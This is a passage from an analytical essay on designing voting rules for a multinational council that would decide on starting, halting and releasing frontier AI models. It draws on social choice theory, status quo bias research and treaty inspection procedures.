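Allowing amendments can cause delay, as in the experiment with students, and governments may break a technical plan by changing one part of it. Amendments may also discourage experts from sharing what they know, because others can use it to rewrite their proposal. In an experiment on this problem, *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018), biased experts still gave useful information, though less when their biases were extreme. With milder biases, the benefits of letting the legislature choose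 freely outweighed the informational advantage of banning amendments. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) found that the US House of Representatives was less likely to ban amendments when a bill's sponsor was more biased. A council could do the same and allow amendments whenever the company has a large commercial stake.

Voting on each issue separately stops the company from attaching a risky release to something members badly need, such as a security update. It also gives the agenda setter fewer issues to combine strategically. But it rules out compromises across issues and can produce contradictory decisions on linked questions.

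Competing proposals would require a second team with access to the model, which is expensive and gives more people a chance to leak or steal it. In experiments with three-member committees, Eavey (1987), *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, found that simply duplicating the proposer did not make the results more efficient. Success depended on how many proposers there were and how they communicated with the committee. Two teams from the same company might both propose 6.

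**An independent secretariat** with its own right of proposal could offer the council a plan at 3 when the company offers 6. It would need permanent technical staff and would still depend on the company for much of its information. *Legislative committees as information intermediaries* (Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, 2013) models a legislature that appoints a committee to question a lobbyist and draft a bill. It finds that appointing a biased committee can be the best choice, so a secretariat with the same views as the average member may not get the most information from the company. The secretariat should not have the sole right of proposal, because it would then become an agenda setter itself.

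**A fixed timetable** prevents the company from waiting to submit its proposal until the old permission is about to expire. A charter could require the plan and all test results sixty days before the vote, and require the vote at least a month before any related permission lapses. Urgent improvements would then have to wait, and a vote may fall due before the evaluators have finished. But Ali and colleagues find that an agenda setter prefers a moderate number of rounds with a fixed end to a process in which members can reconsider indefinitely. The timetable should therefore fix when the council first votes but leave members free to reopen the decision.

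Oregon's experience also suggests a milder default, such as keeping the older model in limited use after a failed vote. This adds little risk when limited use is known to be safe. Otherwise, the council would be accepting a continuing risk to improve its bargaining position, so it should keep "no deployment" as the default and rely on amendments.

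## Answering the objection that unequal thresholds are unfair

If a rule requires seven votes to deploy a model and three to halt it, a vote of six states to three in favor of deployment keeps the model out of use, although twice as many states supported deployment as opposed it. The losing states will call that unfair and can cite a well-known theorem in support, so a drafter who proposes these thresholds needs an answer.

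### May's theorem

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. As Goodin and List explain them, these are:

- Decisiveness: every possible pattern of votes produces a result, which may be a tie.
- Anonymity: the number of votes for each option matters, but not who cast them.
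- Neutrality: the rule treats the two options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: gaining a vote never hurts an option, and one changed vote is enough to break a tie.

If all nine states vote, and it takes seven votes to start using a model and three to stop, the model is in use when at least seven states want it and out of use otherwise. This rule always produces a result without ties, any two states could swap votes without changing that result, and an extra supporter never causes a withdrawal. The only condition it fails is neutrality, which requires that reversing every vote reverses the result. With six states in favour and three against, the model stays out of use, and it still stays out if all nine switch sides. The same happens whenever three to six states are in favour, which covers 420 of the 512 possible voting patterns.

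Equal thresholds are neutral only if both are five votes. Requiring seven votes to start and seven to stop favours whichever option is already in force, while requiring seven to start and three to stop always favours caution.

### The case against favouring one option

A rule of seven and three gives the same results as a simple majority in which every vote against the model counts three times. With that weighting, a vote of six to three in favor becomes six to nine and the model stays out of use, while seven to two becomes seven to six and the council deploys it. Few governments would sign a charter that openly gave cautious states three votes each.

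The rule also seems to assume the answer to the question the council is voting on. Goodin and List cite Barry's complaint that the default could not win the required majority either. Three states can keep a model out of use even though they could never find seven votes for doing so. An objector can ask why one side should have to meet a standard that the other doesn't.

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg bases a broader objection on respect for voters. Schwartzberg argues that people began to count votes, instead of judging the shouts of a crowd, because they thought each voter's judgement worth counting. Supermajority rules arose later as an alternative to unanimity, for example in the medieval church, where a unanimity rule let a few mistaken electors prevent the choice of a pope. Using supermajority rules to restrain majorities is a more recent idea, and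 Schwartzberg considers it an affront to voters' dignity because it gives some judgements more weight than others. In 2005, for example, a proposed electoral system in British Columbia won 57.7% of the vote and majorities in 77 of 79 districts, but failed because the government had required 60%.

The law professor Adrian Vermeule, reviewing the book in The New Republic (*The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*), adds that counting votes makes the inequality obvious, because everyone can see that the smaller number won. If this happens repeatedly, it may destroy the members' goodwill.

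The argument from dignity applies less directly to a council of states. One vote per state already gives New Zealand, with about five million people, as much say as the United States, with about 340 million, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm live in countries with no vote. The warning about goodwill applies more directly, because governments that keep losing to a minority can leave the council.

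### Whether majority rule protects minorities better

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that supermajorities leave minorities less protected, contrary to what their supporters usually say. In The New Republic's summary, a high threshold also makes it harder for a minority to form a coalition against a policy that already harms it. A state that wants to overturn a decision needs four partners if every decision takes five votes, and six if every decision takes seven. A state that didn't know which decisions it would dislike, and wanted to avoid being stuck with a terrible one, would therefore choose simple majority.

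A high threshold can also leave a small group with no influence. Suppose the council splits into blocs of four, three and two states. With a threshold of five, any two blocs can pass a motion, so the smallest is as useful a partner as the others. With a threshold of seven, a motion passes if both larger blocs support it and fails otherwise, so the smallest bloc's votes never change the result. A stop threshold of three doesn't help the smallest bloc, because its two votes aren't enough alone and either of the other blocs can halt a run without them.

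Schwartzberg proposed a more precise protection when interviewed by Bullock and Long (2024) for *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg*. A vulnerable group would get a veto over a narrow set of decisions, as an Indigenous group might over its water rights. A laboratory's charter could give each state a veto over data centres on its own territory. This wouldn't work for a model that endangers every member, because all nine would have the same claim to a veto, and any decision about the model would then require unanimity.

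Schwartzberg would slow majorities down, for instance by requiring a second vote after a delay. In *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, Eric Posner objects that such delays bring back the bias towards the status quo. That bias can be as large as the one a higher threshold creates. If each of nine members voted by coin toss, a motion that needed two separate simple majorities would pass 25% of the time, about as often as one that needed six votes once. The delay may still be worthwhile, because members can learn something between the two votes.

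### When the council cannot reopen a decision

McGann's argument relies on members being able to reopen a decision, but for some decisions that is possible only if the vote goes one way. If the council votes against releasing a model's weights, supporters can try again next quarter, but after a release no later coalition can recall the copies. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the Leave campaigner Nigel Farage said that a 52–48 defeat would be "unfinished business", but Leave's narrow win gave the other side no such second chance.

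Repeated votes therefore favour the irreversible option. Suppose each of the nine states independently favours release with probability 0.4 in each vote, and the council votes every quarter for two years. Under a simple majority rule, at least one of the eight votes passes 92% of the time, even though most states usually oppose release. With a threshold of seven states, this falls to 18%. Real governments don't decide afresh each quarter, so the true difference would probably be smaller.

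Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, modelled this problem for a large electorate. In each period some voters would gain from an irreversible step in the short term and others would lose, and the share of gainers varies at random. Simple majority is best if voters can reverse the step. If they can't, those who would gain today give too little weight to keeping the choice open, so a simple majority may take the step too easily. Suppose every share of gainers is equally likely and each period matters *δ* times as much as the one before. Their equations then give a best threshold of

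(1 − √(1 − *δ*))/*δ*

of the voters. This is two thirds when *δ* is 0.75 and 76% when it is 0.9, or roughly six and seven votes out of nine. They also find that setting the threshold too low can cost much more than setting it too high.

A simpler model leads to a similar result. In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012), voters can approve an irreversible project now or wait until they know more about how it will affect them. Simple majority is best in the paper's symmetric case if voters must decide once and for all. If they can wait, the best threshold is between about 64% and two thirds, so a group of nine would need six votes.

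Neither model includes the possibility of a catastrophe, which would be a reason for a higher threshold. They also leave out rivals who may act while the group waits. If another country released a similar AI model in the meantime, the council could not recover the lost time either, and the case for a high threshold would be weaker.

Moldovanu and Rosar suggest a more even-handed rule, in which either option needs a large margin to become final. The council could release the weights if seven states agreed, rule out release for good if seven opposed it, and otherwise vote again later. This would stop supporters from bringing the question back indefinitely, but a permanent refusal might look unwise once defences had improved.

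States also have less reason to accept a defeat they can't reverse. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, argues that outvoted minorities are less willing to accept a decision when it is irreversible, when they have more at stake than the majority, and when they have their own territory. A state outvoted on releasing weights could meet all three conditions. Bangert (2020), in *Democratic majority principle in trouble?*, raises a similar problem for environmental policy, where the promise that a minority may win later means less if today's decisions have already limited the choices.

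McGann's argument therefore applies to some decisions more than others. The council can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so a simple majority may be good enough for both deploying and halting it, if the council can enforce a halt before serious harm occurs. The argument mostly fails for decisions to release weights.

### Equal voters and unequal options

Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* answers the objection from May's theorem by distinguishing equal treatment of voters from equal treatment of options. A supermajority rule treats voters equally because each still has one vote. It is not neutral between options, but this shows only that it favours one of them and needs a justification. Such a bias can be justified, just as people who tend to overeat may sensibly make it harder for themselves to say yes to food than to say no.

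The reply works best if the states in the cautious minority change from vote to vote. Vermeule points out that it is usually clear whom a supermajority rule will help. If the same three governments opposed every deployment, giving each state one vote and requiring seven of the nine votes would have the same effect as giving those three extra votes. A drafter can check for a fixed minority by asking how each of the nine would have voted on the past year's major releases. The equality objection also applies more strongly to a charter that gives one state 52% of the votes, because that charter treats the voters themselves unequally.

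### Unequal stakes

A second reply is that an unwanted deployment is worse than a missed one. Under the earlier calculation based on members' interests, requiring seven votes is best if an unwanted deployment is between 2 and 3.5 times as bad for a state. Giving cautious votes a weight in that same range would make a simple majority produce the same results as the rule of seven and three. The rule therefore relies on an assumption about how bad the two mistakes are, not about whether a particular model is safe. Simple majority, like the Rae–Taylor theorem, assumes that they are about equally bad.

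Goodin and List add that a drafter must justify the size of the bias as well as its direction. They also prove that no rule can give a minority a veto, treat both options alike, and produce a decision whenever one side has more votes. Some bodies can leave a question undecided, but a training run is either under way or not, so a council that wants a minority veto has to favour either running it or not running it.

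Schwartzberg accepts an exception for juries, which may need a supermajority to protect innocent people. In the book's fifth chapter, *Equality, Majority Rule, and Supermajorities* (2013), she allows that supermajority rules can be valuable when the risk of a wrong decision is grave. The disagreement is then about whether deploying a frontier model is more like convicting a defendant or passing an ordinary law. The comparison to a conviction is strong when a mistake could kill people and weak when the worst outcome is a commercial failure.

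A state's vote to block a deployment counts the same whether the state is protecting its citizens' lives or its own software companies. *When Should the Majority Rule?* notes that supermajority rules for legislation protect the interests of legislative minorities, but arguably not their rights. Requiring states to publish their reasons might slightly discourage them from blocking deployments to protect their companies.

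### Who bears the losses from a pause

People also lose benefits while a model is out of use, and some of these people live in poor countries with no seat on the council. According to The National (2026), the World Bank said that adopting AI across their economies could help countries in sub-Saharan Africa and elsewhere achieve in a decade what would otherwise take a century. At that rate, a year's delay in adoption would postpone about ten years of ordinary progress.

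Poor countries have waited a long time for new technology before. The benefits of the Industrial Revolution eventually spread, but very slowly. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) notes that income per person was about five times higher in Britain than in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times higher today.

These losses are a good argument against halting everything at once. They are a weaker argument against a pause in frontier training, because countries can keep adopting the models that already exist. The World Bank also doesn't consider building frontier models a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries. The National quotes Nayyar, commenting on the report, as saying that models trained from scratch on local languages now outperform some other models in those languages. Slow adoption may therefore harm poor countries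 more than a short pause at the frontier would.

Poor countries would also share the danger from an accident. The South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) predicts that AI will bring developing countries transformative benefits and risks, and calls for regulation that provides safeguards while promoting innovation. A charter could follow this approach by letting existing services keep running when the council votes to halt training, unless those services are dangerous. It could also require the council to estimate how a long pause would affect countries outside the council, and to give those countries cheaper access to existing models during the pause.

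### What states know when they choose the rule

A third reply is that states can agree on the rule before they know which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock's theory relies on this uncertainty, but governments often know enough to predict who will gain. Vobruba gives the example of Spain, which gained from the Cohesion Fund, the EU's fund for its poorer member states. In the negotiations over the Treaty of Nice, Spain insisted that changes to the fund's rules should continue to require unanimity until 2007, rather than openly defending those gains.

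Something similar is likely with AI, because the industry is concentrated. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, describe how other countries depend on a few countries and large firms for capital and models. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* reports that Africa has 18% of the world's population but less than 1% of its data centre capacity. The United States can expect to gain more than most countries from a successful training run. Among the other founders, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands can expect to sell more chips or chipmaking equipment if training continues.

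But no government can be sure what the next safety test will find or which companies will lead in ten years. US officials delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 this summer, so even the country with the leading companies may sometimes want to stop a model. The reply therefore has some force for a permanent rule that covers every future model, but little if states negotiate the rule when a particular model is ready for release.

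A drafter can restore some of the uncertainty by settling the thresholds before choosing the host country and the contractor. The drafter can also ask each government whether it would accept the same thresholds if a rival hosted the laboratory. If it wouldn't, its support probably depends on the advantage it expects.

### The relabelling test

A charter can also favour one side by accident, because the same choice can be worded as two different motions. If every motion needs seven votes to pass and five of the nine states want training to continue, "Shall training continue?" and "Shall training stop?" both fail, so whoever words the motion decides the outcome.

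A drafter can test a clause by writing each decision both ways, looking up the threshold for each version, and working out the result for every possible number of supporters, from none to nine. If the two versions ever lead to different outcomes, the clause needs rewriting. The results below assume that everyone votes.

| Votes to continue | Votes to stop | Numbers of supporters for which the wording decides |
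|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3 to 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 and 6 |
| 7 | 3 | None |
| 5 | 5 | None |
| 7 | 1 | 7 and 8 |

Requiring seven votes to start and only three to stop passes the test, even though it looks less fair than requiring seven for both, which fails. The seven-and-three rule still favours stopping, but the members agreed to that bias, and nobody can reverse it by rewording the question.

The drafter should repeat the test with abstentions. In May's version of simple majority, as Hansen (2009) presents it in *Kenneth O. May*, the option that more voters prefer wins, and indifferent voters count for neither side. Suppose a charter instead requires five votes out of nine. If four states want training to continue, three want it to stop and two abstain, a motion to continue and a motion to stop would both fail, so the outcome again depends on how the motion is worded. Counting only the votes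 cast solves this problem, except when there is a tie.

For a rule of seven and three, the simplest solution is to define the threshold by the outcome: "Training may continue only while at least seven members support it, however a motion is worded." The same clause should cover motions to extend a pause, lift a restriction or suspend a halt, because each is also a vote on whether training continues.

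## Telling a biased mind from a biased rule

Relabelling a motion can expose bias in a voting rule, but not in the people who wrote it. "Status quo bias" can refer to either. A rule favours the status quo when its thresholds make both starting and stopping hard. This creates a history-dependent range of vote shares, within which the outcome depends on whether the activity is already running. A person is biased toward the status quo when an option seems better to them merely because it is already in place.

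Nine clear-headed delegates who need seven votes for every motion will often leave things as they are, and nine delegates biased towards the status quo may do the same under simple majority. The remedies differ, since changing the thresholds doesn't change how delegates think. A rule that requires seven votes to start an activity but only three to stop it favours caution rather than the status quo.

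### How strongly people prefer what is in place

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students questionnaires about imaginary decisions. Some students saw a list of options with none described as the current arrangement, while others saw the same list with one option described that way. In one question, a commission divided its budget between safer cars and safer highways. When the question mentioned no existing budget, 18% of students chose a split of 70% to 30%. That rose to 52% when this split was the existing budget, and fell to 16% when a different split was.

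Across the questions, if a share *x* of students chose an option when no option was already in place, about 0.17 + 0.83*x* chose it when it was in place and about 0.83*x* when another option was. If two options were equally popular, the one in place would therefore get about 59% and the other about 41%.

People who had to choose a number also stayed too close to the previous one. Students gave a town an average of 153,000 acre-feet of water when an earlier official had given it 100,000, and an average of 200,000 when the official had given it 300,000. A drafter who starts from another charter's two-thirds rule may likewise adjust it too little.

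The students had no money at stake, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real choices of health insurance at Harvard. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the traditional main plan, compared with 23% of recent enrolees. Only about 3% of employees switched plans each year. Some long-standing members may have had a good reason to stay, such as keeping their doctor.

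*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans each. It found the bias in choices about the safety budget, investments and jobs, but little or none in the choice of a car's colour. The researchers suggest that changing the colour has almost no drawbacks and a certain result, while participants could imagine hidden drawbacks in the other changes. Some of the bias measured in these experiments may therefore be reasonable caution.

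To compare the effect of biased members with that of a biased rule, suppose each of the nine member states would independently favour a run half the time if there were no status quo. Suppose also that biased members favour it 59% of the time once it is under way and 41% of the time before it starts.

| Votes to start and to stop | Members | Chance that an idle run starts | Chance that a run under way continues |
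|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | Unbiased | 50% | 50% |
| 5 and 5 | Biased | 29% | 71% |
| 7 and 7 | Unbiased | 9% | 91% |
| 7 and 7 | Biased | 3% | 97% |
| 7 and 3 | Unbiased | 9% | 9% |
| 7 and 3 | Biased | 3% | 21% |

In this example, the rule has a larger effect than the bias. Requiring seven votes both to start and to stop a run creates a wider gap between the chance of starting it and the chance of continuing it than biased members do under simple majority. But even under the matching thresholds of seven votes to start and three to stop, biased members are about seven times as likely to continue a run as to start it.

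Governments may show a stronger bias than students, because officials have reputations and past spending to defend. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite the investigation of the Teton Dam disaster, which found that the US Bureau of Reclamation had never halted a dam once construction began, even when safety flaws emerged. A council would make a similar mistake if it spent another $600 million to finish a model worth only $500 million because it had already spent $400 million.

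### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

In most of these studies, keeping the status quo also meant doing nothing, so people may have preferred inaction more than the status quo itself. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe an earlier experiment in which they asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could also kill the child. Someone who wanted only to keep the child alive would accept any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000. Most people would accept only a risk well below 9 in 10,000. The highest risk this group would accept averaged about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept none.

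People became much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012) reports that they became more reluctant when some children belonged to a risk group that no available test could identify, although the overall risk was the same. A delegate might likewise become more reluctant to deploy an AI model after hearing about a test that nobody can run.

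In *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), Ritov and Baron separated the two biases with scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted, and found that people still preferred inaction. Baron and Ritov note that Schweitzer found both a preference for inaction and a separate preference for the status quo.

This gives a drafter another reason to consider expiry clauses. When a run continues until the council stops it, attachment to the status quo and the preference for inaction both favour continuing. When permission lapses unless the council renews it, attachment to the status quo still favours continuing, but the preference for inaction favours letting the run end. The effect on delegates may be weak, because they have to vote either way.

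Delegates may also be less prone to omission bias because they decide for other people. In an online study described in Scientific American, 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5% chance of doing so. Those playing a parent, a doctor or a medical director chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves.

Baron and Ritov call the preference a mistake because it leads to worse outcomes, but many people believe that causing a death is morally worse than failing to prevent one. A government that holds this view can, without contradiction, worry more about deaths from a model it releases than about deaths the model could have prevented. It should state this view openly, because other members may not share it.

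### The reversal test

Laboratory averages can't show whether a particular supporter of a rule is biased. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to check:

1. Someone believes that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If that would also be bad, ask why the present level is better than the levels on either side.
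4. If there is no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The main example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence. Many people who object to it would also object to lowering intelligence, so they must believe that today's level is about right. Bostrom and Ord argue that this is unlikely without a special reason, because few possible levels can be better than both of their neighbours. The test shifts the burden of proof to the objectors but doesn't show that they are wrong.

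Suppose a charter lets a run continue only while seven of the nine states support it, so that any three can stop it. The charter's supporters oppose lowering the requirement to six. If they also would not raise it to eight, which would let any two states stop the run, they need a reason for choosing seven. If they would raise it, they are not attached to the present number, but they should then say whether they would go on to nine.

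Supporters of a threshold of seven can give a reason for it, such as the earlier calculation for members who consider an unwanted run three times as bad as an unwanted stop. But a supporter who can say only that seven was in the first draft fails the test.

This failure would be weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because one vote is a large step in a council of nine. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. The test would be more informative in an organisation with 190 members, where one vote is a smaller step.

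The test also applies to people who oppose any slowdown because they see continued scaling, the training of ever larger models, as the natural course. They can be asked whether they would want governments to double the pace by paying for more data centres. People who say yes pass the test, but they still have to show that faster is better. People who say no have to explain why today's pace is best, even though it results from competition, investment and the supply of chips, and nobody chose it for its effect on the world. They might answer that a slowdown would require a treaty that rivals would break. If true, that is a good reason to oppose a slowdown even if today's pace isn't ideal.

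### The double reversal test

Supporters of a pause and supporters of scaling can both claim to defend the status quo. A pause preserves the present level of AI capability, while continued scaling preserves the present rate of growth. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test makes use of this ambiguity. It starts with someone who thinks that raising and lowering human intelligence would both be bad:

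1. A poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Should people take the therapy?
2. Suppose they should. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, and because the therapy is permanent, people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. Should they prevent this, for example by adding more poison?
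3. If not, they have accepted that the higher level is better. There is then a strong case that the therapy would have been worth taking even without the poison.

The first answer would preserve the existing level of intelligence, and the second would preserve whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Bostrom and Ord think this test is harder to escape than the simple one, because someone who judges the second situation as a whole has already accounted for risk and for the drawbacks of change.

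An AI version could start with a breakthrough in chip design that is about to double the pace of training. Governments introduce a safety review that keeps training at today's pace. Years later chips become scarce, and with the review still in place, training is slower than it is today. Someone who would keep the review at that point has a reason to want one today, even without a breakthrough.

But the story can also be reversed. Governments might subsidise chips during a shortage, and someone who would keep the subsidy afterwards would have a reason to want faster progress now. The test therefore favours neither side in advance. It is also less reliable for AI than for the water supply, because the models and their dangers would change between the two decisions.

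### Good reasons to keep what exists

**Transition costs** can justify keeping an arrangement that nobody would choose from scratch. Bostrom and Ord mention the United States' reluctance to adopt metric units. They also accept that making everyone four inches taller might not be worth the cost of altering clothes, buildings and vehicles. But the benefits of a change may last long after its one-time transition costs. In an AI council, switching off a model that hospitals use would have real transition costs, but changing a threshold before anyone has signed the charter would have almost none.

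The argument from risk is that a change with small possible gains and large possible losses is best avoided. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change can also go better than expected, so uncertainty favours the status quo only when the expected losses exceed the expected gains. The losses may well be larger for a frontier model, but the argument then supports the safer option whether or not it is the status quo, so it is also a reason to stop a dangerous run that is already under way.

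Other critics question how much the test can establish. Clarke (2016) argues that it needs modification, that people can meet its burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they think. Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* suggests that inherited inclinations such as status quo bias probably still have some adaptive value. That is a weak reason to trust them about AI, because evolution shaped them in very different conditions.

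*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) gives the most developed defence of the status quo. It builds on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have a reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something equally good or slightly better. In the Book of Job, Job loses his children and later has ten more, but the new children don't make up for losing the first. The same may be true of works of art, cultures and institutions. On this view, someone who opposes changing human intelligence in either direction can pass the reversal test by arguing that both changes would damage existing ways of life.

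Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reason to preserve something can be outweighed. That reason also applies only to things that are valuable for their own sake. Suppose a genie offered to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost or risk. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because Britain drives on it now. A voting threshold is more like a side of the road than a work of art, so the principle gives no reason to keep seven votes over six. It could support caution about deploying a model that would wipe out a language or a craft, but it gives little support to continued scaling, which replaces existing things.

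*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog essay, objects that the principle directly expresses status quo bias. If so, that would be a reason to distrust the principle's intuitive appeal, but would not show that the principle is false.

### A procedure for a drafting group

Asking delegates whether they are biased is unlikely to help. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students readily believed that the group had shown the bias, but doubted that they had personally. A drafting group can examine its arguments instead:

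1. Write the case for the proposed rule without mentioning what happens now. Leave out words such as "keep", "already", "natural" and "interfere". List the possible thresholds without marking the one in the current draft.
2. Swap the default. If frontier training is going on, imagine that it stopped everywhere five years ago and that the vote is about resuming it. Then make the case again.
3. Keep the arguments that work in both versions. If an argument works in only one, look for a real cost of changing course behind it, and estimate that cost.

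The next table applies the last two steps to some arguments that delegates might make.

| Argument when training is under way | After the swap | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can recall published weights | Still true | Keep it |
| A pause would interfere with progress | Resuming would be the interference | Drop it |
| Nobody has proved that training is dangerous | Nobody has proved that resuming is safe | Replace it with an estimate of the risk |
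| The council has already spent $400 million | It has spent nothing | Count only the lower cost of finishing |
| Hospitals depend on the current model | They have other arrangements | Estimate the cost of switching |
| Rivals will overtake the council | True only if rivals are training | Find out what they would do |

A larger group can copy the design of the original experiment. The chair gives half the delegates a briefing that describes the proposed rule as already in force, and gives the other half the same briefing with the alternative in force. If each half prefers the rule its briefing described as in force, the delegates should go back to the first step before they vote.

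## What existing organisations show

A few international organisations already set different voting thresholds for starting and stopping something, or for approving and rejecting it. Their records show how such rules work when governments have a stake in the outcome. The seven cases here concern chemical weapons inspections, nuclear test inspections, sanctions on Iran, trade rulings, tariffs, seabed mining and whaling.

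These cases are limited evidence. The organisations were chosen for their unusual voting rules, so they are not a fair sample, and organisations with ordinary rules may have done better or worse. Governments also had other reasons for acting as they did, so the voting rule may explain only part of each result. None of the cases concerns a technology that changes every month. Governments spent years arguing about whaling, but if a council took that long to decide on an AI model, the model would be out of use before the vote.

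### Starting an inspection and stopping one

An inspection is a safety measure, so a rule that makes inspections easy to start favours caution. Voting for an inspection therefore resembles voting to halt a training run more than voting to begin one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection needs no approval. The Executive Council can cancel it only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. The council has 41 members, so this takes 31 votes. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote. If both sit on the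 council, 31 of the other 39 members must agree, so any nine of them can prevent the cancellation by not voting.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, works the other way round. Any member of the CTBTO, the organisation set up to verify the ban, can request an inspection, but preparations stop unless at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve the inspection within 96 hours (CTBTO, 2023). Most other matters of substance need two thirds of the council, or 34 votes, so inspections are slightly easier to approve than most other important decisions.

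Once an inspection begins, the treaty's default changes to letting it continue. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and they carry on unless a majority of all members vote within 72 hours to end the inspection.

| Decision | Votes needed, out of 51 | What happens without those votes |
|---|---|---|
| Start an inspection | 30 to approve | No inspection |
| Continue after the progress report | 26 to end it | The inspection continues |
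| Drill for evidence | 26 to approve | No drilling |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 26 to approve | The inspection ends |
| End it early because the inspectors recommend it | 34 to refuse | The inspection ends |

In a body of 51 members, starting an inspection takes 30 votes and stopping one takes 26. With 26 to 29 supporters, the outcome therefore depends on whether the inspection has already started. An inspection with 28 supporters cannot start, but one that starts with 30 and then loses two continues, because the other 23 members are too few to stop it. If the two thresholds added up to 52 instead of 56, past decisions would not matter.

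The rules for continuing and extending an inspection give the same result when all 51 members vote, because the inspection then needs 26 supporters under either rule, but they can give different results when members abstain. Suppose 20 members support an inspection, 15 oppose it and 16 abstain. It continues after the progress report, because only 15 vote to end it, but it can't continue past the sixtieth day, because only 20 vote to extend it. Governments often abstain to avoid offending either side, so a drafter should decide which outcome an abstention helps.

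The last row of the table may be the most useful for an AI laboratory. When the inspectors recommend stopping, overruling them takes 34 votes, so 18 members who agree with them or abstain are enough to end the inspection. A laboratory's safety evaluators could have similar standing, with their recommendation to halt a run taking effect unless seven of the nine states voted within three days to reject it. Three states could then secure a halt, as they can under a stop threshold of three, but they could do so by abstaining instead of having to propose the halt against an ally's wishes.

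If every council member decided by tossing a coin, an inspection would go ahead more than 99.9% of the time under the chemical weapons rule and about 13% of the time under the nuclear test rule. The difference is mostly because members vote on whether to cancel a chemical weapons inspection, but on whether to approve a nuclear test inspection.

Both treaties also discourage frivolous requests. The chemical weapons council can consider making a state that abuses the procedure pay some of the costs. The test-ban council can charge such a state for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or suspend its right to sit on the council. A charter that lets one state halt a run could include similar penalties, but they would have to be mild enough that a state could make an honest mistake without losing its right to halt another run.

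Neither rule has a record that shows how well it works. No state had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2025. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, because all 44 states on a fixed list must ratify it first, so its council has never voted on an inspection. States may not have requested challenge inspections because the threat of one deters cheating, or because governments hesitate to accuse one another in public. If the second explanation is right, governments on an AI council might also hesitate to exercise a right to halt a run, which would make the right of little use. This is another reason to let evaluators start the process.

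These shares would be stricter in a small council if the accusing and accused states could not vote. In a council of nine, three quarters is seven votes, so all seven remaining states would have to agree to cancel an inspection, and any one of them could block the cancellation. Under the test-ban share, starting an inspection would take six of the seven, so any two could prevent it. A drafter who borrows a rule from a larger organisation should recalculate it with the excluded members left out.

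### Sanctions that returned because a vote failed

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed the agreement in Resolution 2231, which lifted the UN's sanctions but included a way to restore them, known as "snapback".

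The Security Council has 15 members. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. Under the normal procedure, Russia or China could therefore have vetoed any attempt to restore the sanctions. The text in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) avoids this by having the council vote on the opposite motion:

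1. A state that takes part in the agreement notifies the council of what it considers a significant failure to meet the commitments.
2. Within 30 days the council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one within ten days, the council's president must do so.
3. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

Sievers and Daws (2020) report in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme* that some diplomats have called this "reversing the power of the veto". Normally one permanent member can block sanctions, but here one could restore them by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted. Sievers and Daws add that the resolution could also fail for lack of votes, which gives the ten elected members some influence. Any seven members could restore the sanctions by withholding their support.

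The second step also means that nobody can prevent the vote by declining to submit a motion.

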